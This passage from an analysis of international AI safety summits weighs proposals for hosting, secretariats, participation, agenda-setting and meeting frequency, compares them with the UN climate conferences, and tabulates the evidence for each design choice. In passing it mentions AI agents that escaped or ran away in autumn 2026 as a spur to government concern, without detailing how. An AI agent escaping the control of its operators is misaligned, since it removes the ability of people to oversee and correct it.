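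Besides the incidents, advances in AI and a change of British prime minister are possible causes. The call also cites warnings from scientists and company executives, who were reacting to rapid progress as well as to particular break-ins. More capable agents would have worried governments even if none had escaped. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and signed there in 2026, after Burnham had become prime minister. He might have signed even without an incident. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records him thanking Macron for his work on AI cooperation.

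The summits did more to shape what governments proposed once they were worried, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows. The Paris Call builds explicitly on the commitments companies made in Seoul and gives a role to the network of institutes that began there. It does not mention Bletchley, New Delhi or even France's own summit of 2025. The summits deserve only part of the credit, because some of the same ideas were available elsewhere, for example in the G7's Hiroshima process and in European and Californian law.

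Almost every proposal from the autumn of 2026, from the Call for Control to the planned Manchester Compact, includes incident reporting, but hardly any include limits on what companies may build. Incidents seem to have made governments willing to share information, which has few drawbacks for them, but not yet to accept restrictions that could put their own companies at a disadvantage. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a useful test of how long the concern lasts. If there are no new incidents before then and safety again becomes a lower priority on the programme, that would be further evidence that the summits respond to existing attention more than they generate it.

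## What organisers, participants and observers report about summit design

The organisers of the Geneva summit are getting plenty of advice, mostly from people who planned earlier AI summits, attended them or could not get into the important sessions. These people can report who wrote the first draft of a declaration, whose objections changed it and who never saw it. They can't observe a summit's net effect, because they can't see what would have happened that year without it, and an official who spent six months on a declaration is likely to believe that it was worth writing.

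Velasco and colleagues give the most detailed advice, in a memo written shortly before the Paris summit. The thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report; and two employees of Google DeepMind, which signed the Seoul commitments. They describe the memo as a practical guide rather than academic research, and say that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

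They argue that regular meetings drove action because companies that made promises in Seoul knew they would have to present the results in Paris. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, report that companies also gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks between the two summits, at a conference in November 2024. Four of the five authors also worked on the memo, so their account is not independent, but the rush of frameworks around the Paris deadline supports it.

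The memo offers less evidence for its claim that the summits strengthened safety teams inside companies. Putnam could identify the officials whom the Bonn summit had strengthened, but Velasco and colleagues name no company where this happened and no decision that the summits changed. The two Google DeepMind authors may have seen it happen, though their employer also benefits from appearing to take summits seriously. Testimony from a manager who had opposed a safety team and lost would be more convincing.

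### Five design choices

Velasco and colleagues want the summits to focus on the most capable AI systems, because no other forum is devoted to them. They propose two tracks. In the first, a core group of leading AI countries would negotiate about advanced AI, with the main companies taking part as members or observers. In the second, a much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Most of their other recommendations depend on this division.

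So far, governments have volunteered to host. The memo lists four alternatives: a fixed rotation like the G7's, a vote among countries that bid, rotation between world regions, and joint hosting. It recommends rotating the summit between regions and having core countries in each region bid to host, with the host chosen two years ahead. Bidding should produce hosts with money and enthusiasm, but it favours rich countries. Velasco and colleagues also prefer neutral venues, which is hard to reconcile with letting only core countries host. Switzerland isn't among the 16 core members they suggest, so under their rules it could not have bid for the 2027 summit. Dennis and colleagues would instead pair a leading AI state with another country, although co-hosts can deadlock.

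The next choice is the secretariat, the staff who keep records, organise meetings and check what happened to earlier promises. The host can supply the staff, a small core team can stay on from one summit to the next, or governments can create a permanent, independent office like the one that runs the UN climate conferences. The memo recommends the core team. A host's own staff can work quickly, but their knowledge is easily lost afterwards. A permanent office keeps that knowledge, but governments have to fund it and agree on where to put it. Putting it at the OECD, for example, would be awkward because China is not a member.

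In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the summits' secretariat was still improvised. For the Geneva summit, the Swiss ministry responsible for communications leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries, according to a government release on the website Berufsbildung Schweiz. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, promises to track commitments from all the summits. It would be assessing some of its own partners, so it would need to publish its evidence.

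A summit can let its host choose the participants, have a fixed membership, add guests to a core group, or admit every country. The two-track plan combines the two middle options. Countries would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or regulations. A small group can reach decisions more easily, but outsiders will see it as a club of powerful countries making rules for everyone else.

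A host can set the agenda alone, run parallel working groups, plan jointly with the hosts before and after it, or defer to an international steering committee. Velasco and colleagues favour joint planning, with a multi-year roadmap that a committee of core countries would oversee. Hosts would control only the second track. This should stop the subject from changing with every host, but it might not have kept safety at the centre. Under this plan, South Korea, France and India would have planned the Paris summit together, and all three wanted a broader programme than Bletchley's. A committee that included the United States would have been unlikely to resist the change in February 2025.

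A fixed roadmap can also go out of date. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider (2026) told the Indian summit that his government had not yet chosen a focus. By August it had chosen innovation and trust, in a framework that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes as open enough to accommodate new developments. That openness could be useful after an autumn in which runaway agents dominated the discussion, provided that the organisers do put the topic on the agenda.

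The last choice is how often to meet. Velasco and colleagues compare a summit every six months with a yearly summit supported by either online working groups or an interim meeting of the core group. They recommend the yearly summit with an interim meeting, where officials could review technical progress and earlier promises. Frequent summits can keep up with AI, but they leave less time to carry out promises and are harder for poorer countries to staff. Dennis and colleagues thought an interval of six to nine months might make sense. The gap between summits has grown from less than seven months (Bletchley to Seoul) to sixteen months (New Delhi to Geneva). Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* notes that the UN will hold its next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Many of the same officials will have to prepare for both.

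### Who should be in the room

In the week of the New Delhi summit, the London think tank Chatham House predicted in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that the summit would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it had too many participants and agendas. It recommended developing solutions in small expert or regional meetings, then using large gatherings to spread the tested and trusted ones. It suggested that states such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland could champion them.

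The companies' safety frameworks developed in roughly this order, and Kingdon's theory of policy windows also supports it. But expert meetings can't supply the political will, and Chatham House says little is possible without Washington and Beijing. It also warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power. Chatham House organises expert meetings, so it has some interest in recommending them.

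Chatham House and the Oxford-led group both want fewer participants, but they disagree about whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues want governments and companies that control frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues say that without the United States and China the summits could become "a largely empty exercise". They add that, apart from the UN, the summits were the only AI forum in which China saw itself as a founding member. This argument is weaker now than it was in January 2025, because the two countries have begun to make arrangements directly.

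*The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a 2024 assessment by the American think tank Brookings, likewise treated a continued focus on safety as the key to success. It noted that the Seoul texts contained much less about next steps on innovation and inclusivity than on safety. It also called the process fragile and correctly identified the coming American election as a turning point. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor.

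Civil society groups complain that they are already excluded. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe a "participation paradox": organisers increasingly invite campaigners and academics to speak on panels but largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Their own event in New Delhi brought together more than 400 people. Yet civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister addressed heads of state and company executives.

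A steering committee member, writing in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, praises the Paris summit's regular working groups and open calls for ideas. Hickok and colleagues say, however, that the working groups' influence varied and that access to the main summit was restricted. Both accounts can be right, because a host can consult many people without taking their advice.

These critics also have an interest, since their organisations run projects on participation, but the documents support their main point. The New Delhi declaration was nearly final eight days before the summit opened, so nothing said on a panel that week changed its substance. Commenting on the draft therefore offers much more influence than attending the summit.

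That suggests a compromise with those who want a small membership. A core group could negotiate the text but publish a draft, accept written comments and explain which ones it used. The Global Network Initiative asks for much of this, along with help with visas and travel. Governments may find it harder to make concessions, however, once a published draft has made their opening positions public. Publishing a draft also wouldn't help everyone equally. Komaitis and Hickok (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, report from a workshop in Geneva that many governments without computing power or technical experts struggle to take part meaningfully even when they are present.

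Wide consultation also tends to widen the agenda. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 written submissions on the Geneva summit. Contributors were frustrated with declarations that nobody carries out, and wanted a few practical products and a credible system for following them up. But their suggestions ranged from AI literacy and tools for small firms to humanitarian law, Swiss computing capacity and better incentives for investors. The organisers say the consultation was not a representative survey, but a host that tried to satisfy all 52 submissions would still end up with the kind of crowded summit that Chatham House criticised.

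### How the climate conferences lost momentum

The UN climate conferences have met yearly for decades, with a permanent secretariat and thousands of observers. *On melting summits* (2014), by the organisation researchers Elke Schüßler, Charles-Clemens Rüling and Bettina Wittneben, examines why these conferences had not led to effective solutions, using records from the first conference in 1995 to the seventeenth in 2011. Schüßler's slides from a talk on the research, *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic?* (2013), list observations at 13 major climate policy events, 28 interviews at two meetings in 2008 and 2009, and 11 later expert interviews. The team also analysed all 204 issues of a bulletin that reported on the conferences.

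Earlier researchers had argued that conferences can bring change because a fixed end date forces people to decide and outsiders can talk to decision-makers they would not normally meet. Schüßler and colleagues found that the climate conferences varied in both respects. At high-stakes meetings, such as Kyoto in 1997 and Copenhagen in 2009, participants felt the deadline strongly, but negotiators and observers mixed less. Routine meetings allowed more time for outsiders but put less pressure on people to decide. One observer welcomed the quiet 2008 conference in Poznań because "everyone is more relaxed".

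After the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, the UN climate conferences became less urgent and less open. More kinds of participants came, the issues multiplied, and negotiators needed more time to coordinate with their own allies. Eventually no one could follow the whole agenda. Schüßler (2011), in *Durban as a case in point*, describes meetings that increasingly dealt with their own process, by postponing decisions, drawing up roadmaps and scheduling further events.

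Attendance remained high because the conferences were still useful to the people who went. Campaign groups could plan their year around a fixed date, meet allies and start new projects. Much of this activity had little to do with the negotiations, so it could thrive even when they stalled. Participants also had an interest in keeping the system going, whether or not it was working.

The organisers of the Copenhagen conference tried to restore urgency. They called it a summit, the UN sought the advertising industry's help with publicity, and leaders held their own series of preparatory meetings. According to the slides, this separated the political talks from the technical ones before the conference began. Rumours spread of a parallel, informal process, and so many people came that the logistics broke down. The publicity raised the stakes but did not bring the governments closer to agreement.

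The study covers one series on an exceptionally hard problem, so it can't show that growth alone caused the deadlock. It also ended too early to cover the Paris Agreement. Schüßler treated the Durban conference's decision to postpone a treaty until 2015 as a symptom of drift, but governments met that deadline with the Paris Agreement, although it doesn't oblige countries to achieve their pledges, so some of what looked like stagnation was slow preparation. Still, the AI series went from one main subject to seven working groups in only four meetings. For anyone who wants to avoid the climate conferences' problems, that expansion is probably a bigger concern than the lack of a permanent office.

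### Which advice has evidence behind it

Several of these recommendations can be compared with the experiments, scores and case histories described earlier.

| Design feature | Relevant finding | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| A dated promise to publish something | Seven companies published their first safety frameworks within a week of the Paris deadline | Good for publication, little for behaviour |
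| A secretariat and monitoring | Climate initiatives that had them tended to produce more | A correlation |
| Regular review of promises | Students who expected final grades gave 19 percent more | Weak, since chance could explain it |
| Interim targets | They modestly helped groups reach a clear final target | One type of game |
| Fewer participants and subjects | Climate conferences stalled as they grew, but 53 countries took part in the nuclear summits | Mixed case histories |
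| Civil society involvement in drafting | No measured effect on whether governments keep promises | Opinion, though fairness is a separate reason for it |
| Bidding to host, joint planning by three hosts, two tracks, yearly summits | No direct test | Opinion |

The nuclear summits offer an alternative to two tracks in their "gift baskets", in which smaller groups of countries promised more than the general text did. Nobody had to define a leading nuclear country or exclude the others, and reluctant governments could not weaken these promises because they did not have to sign them. The host of an AI summit could do the same without creating a new institution.

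A mutual veto roughly doubled contributions in the Auckland experiment, but none of the proposals for the AI summits includes one. AI companies would probably refuse to let competitors veto their safety plans, and the experiment tested pairs of players rather than large groups. A host could still use part of the idea by counting a company's promise as kept only after independent assessors had checked its plan. Based on METR's comparison, half of the published frameworks would have failed that check.
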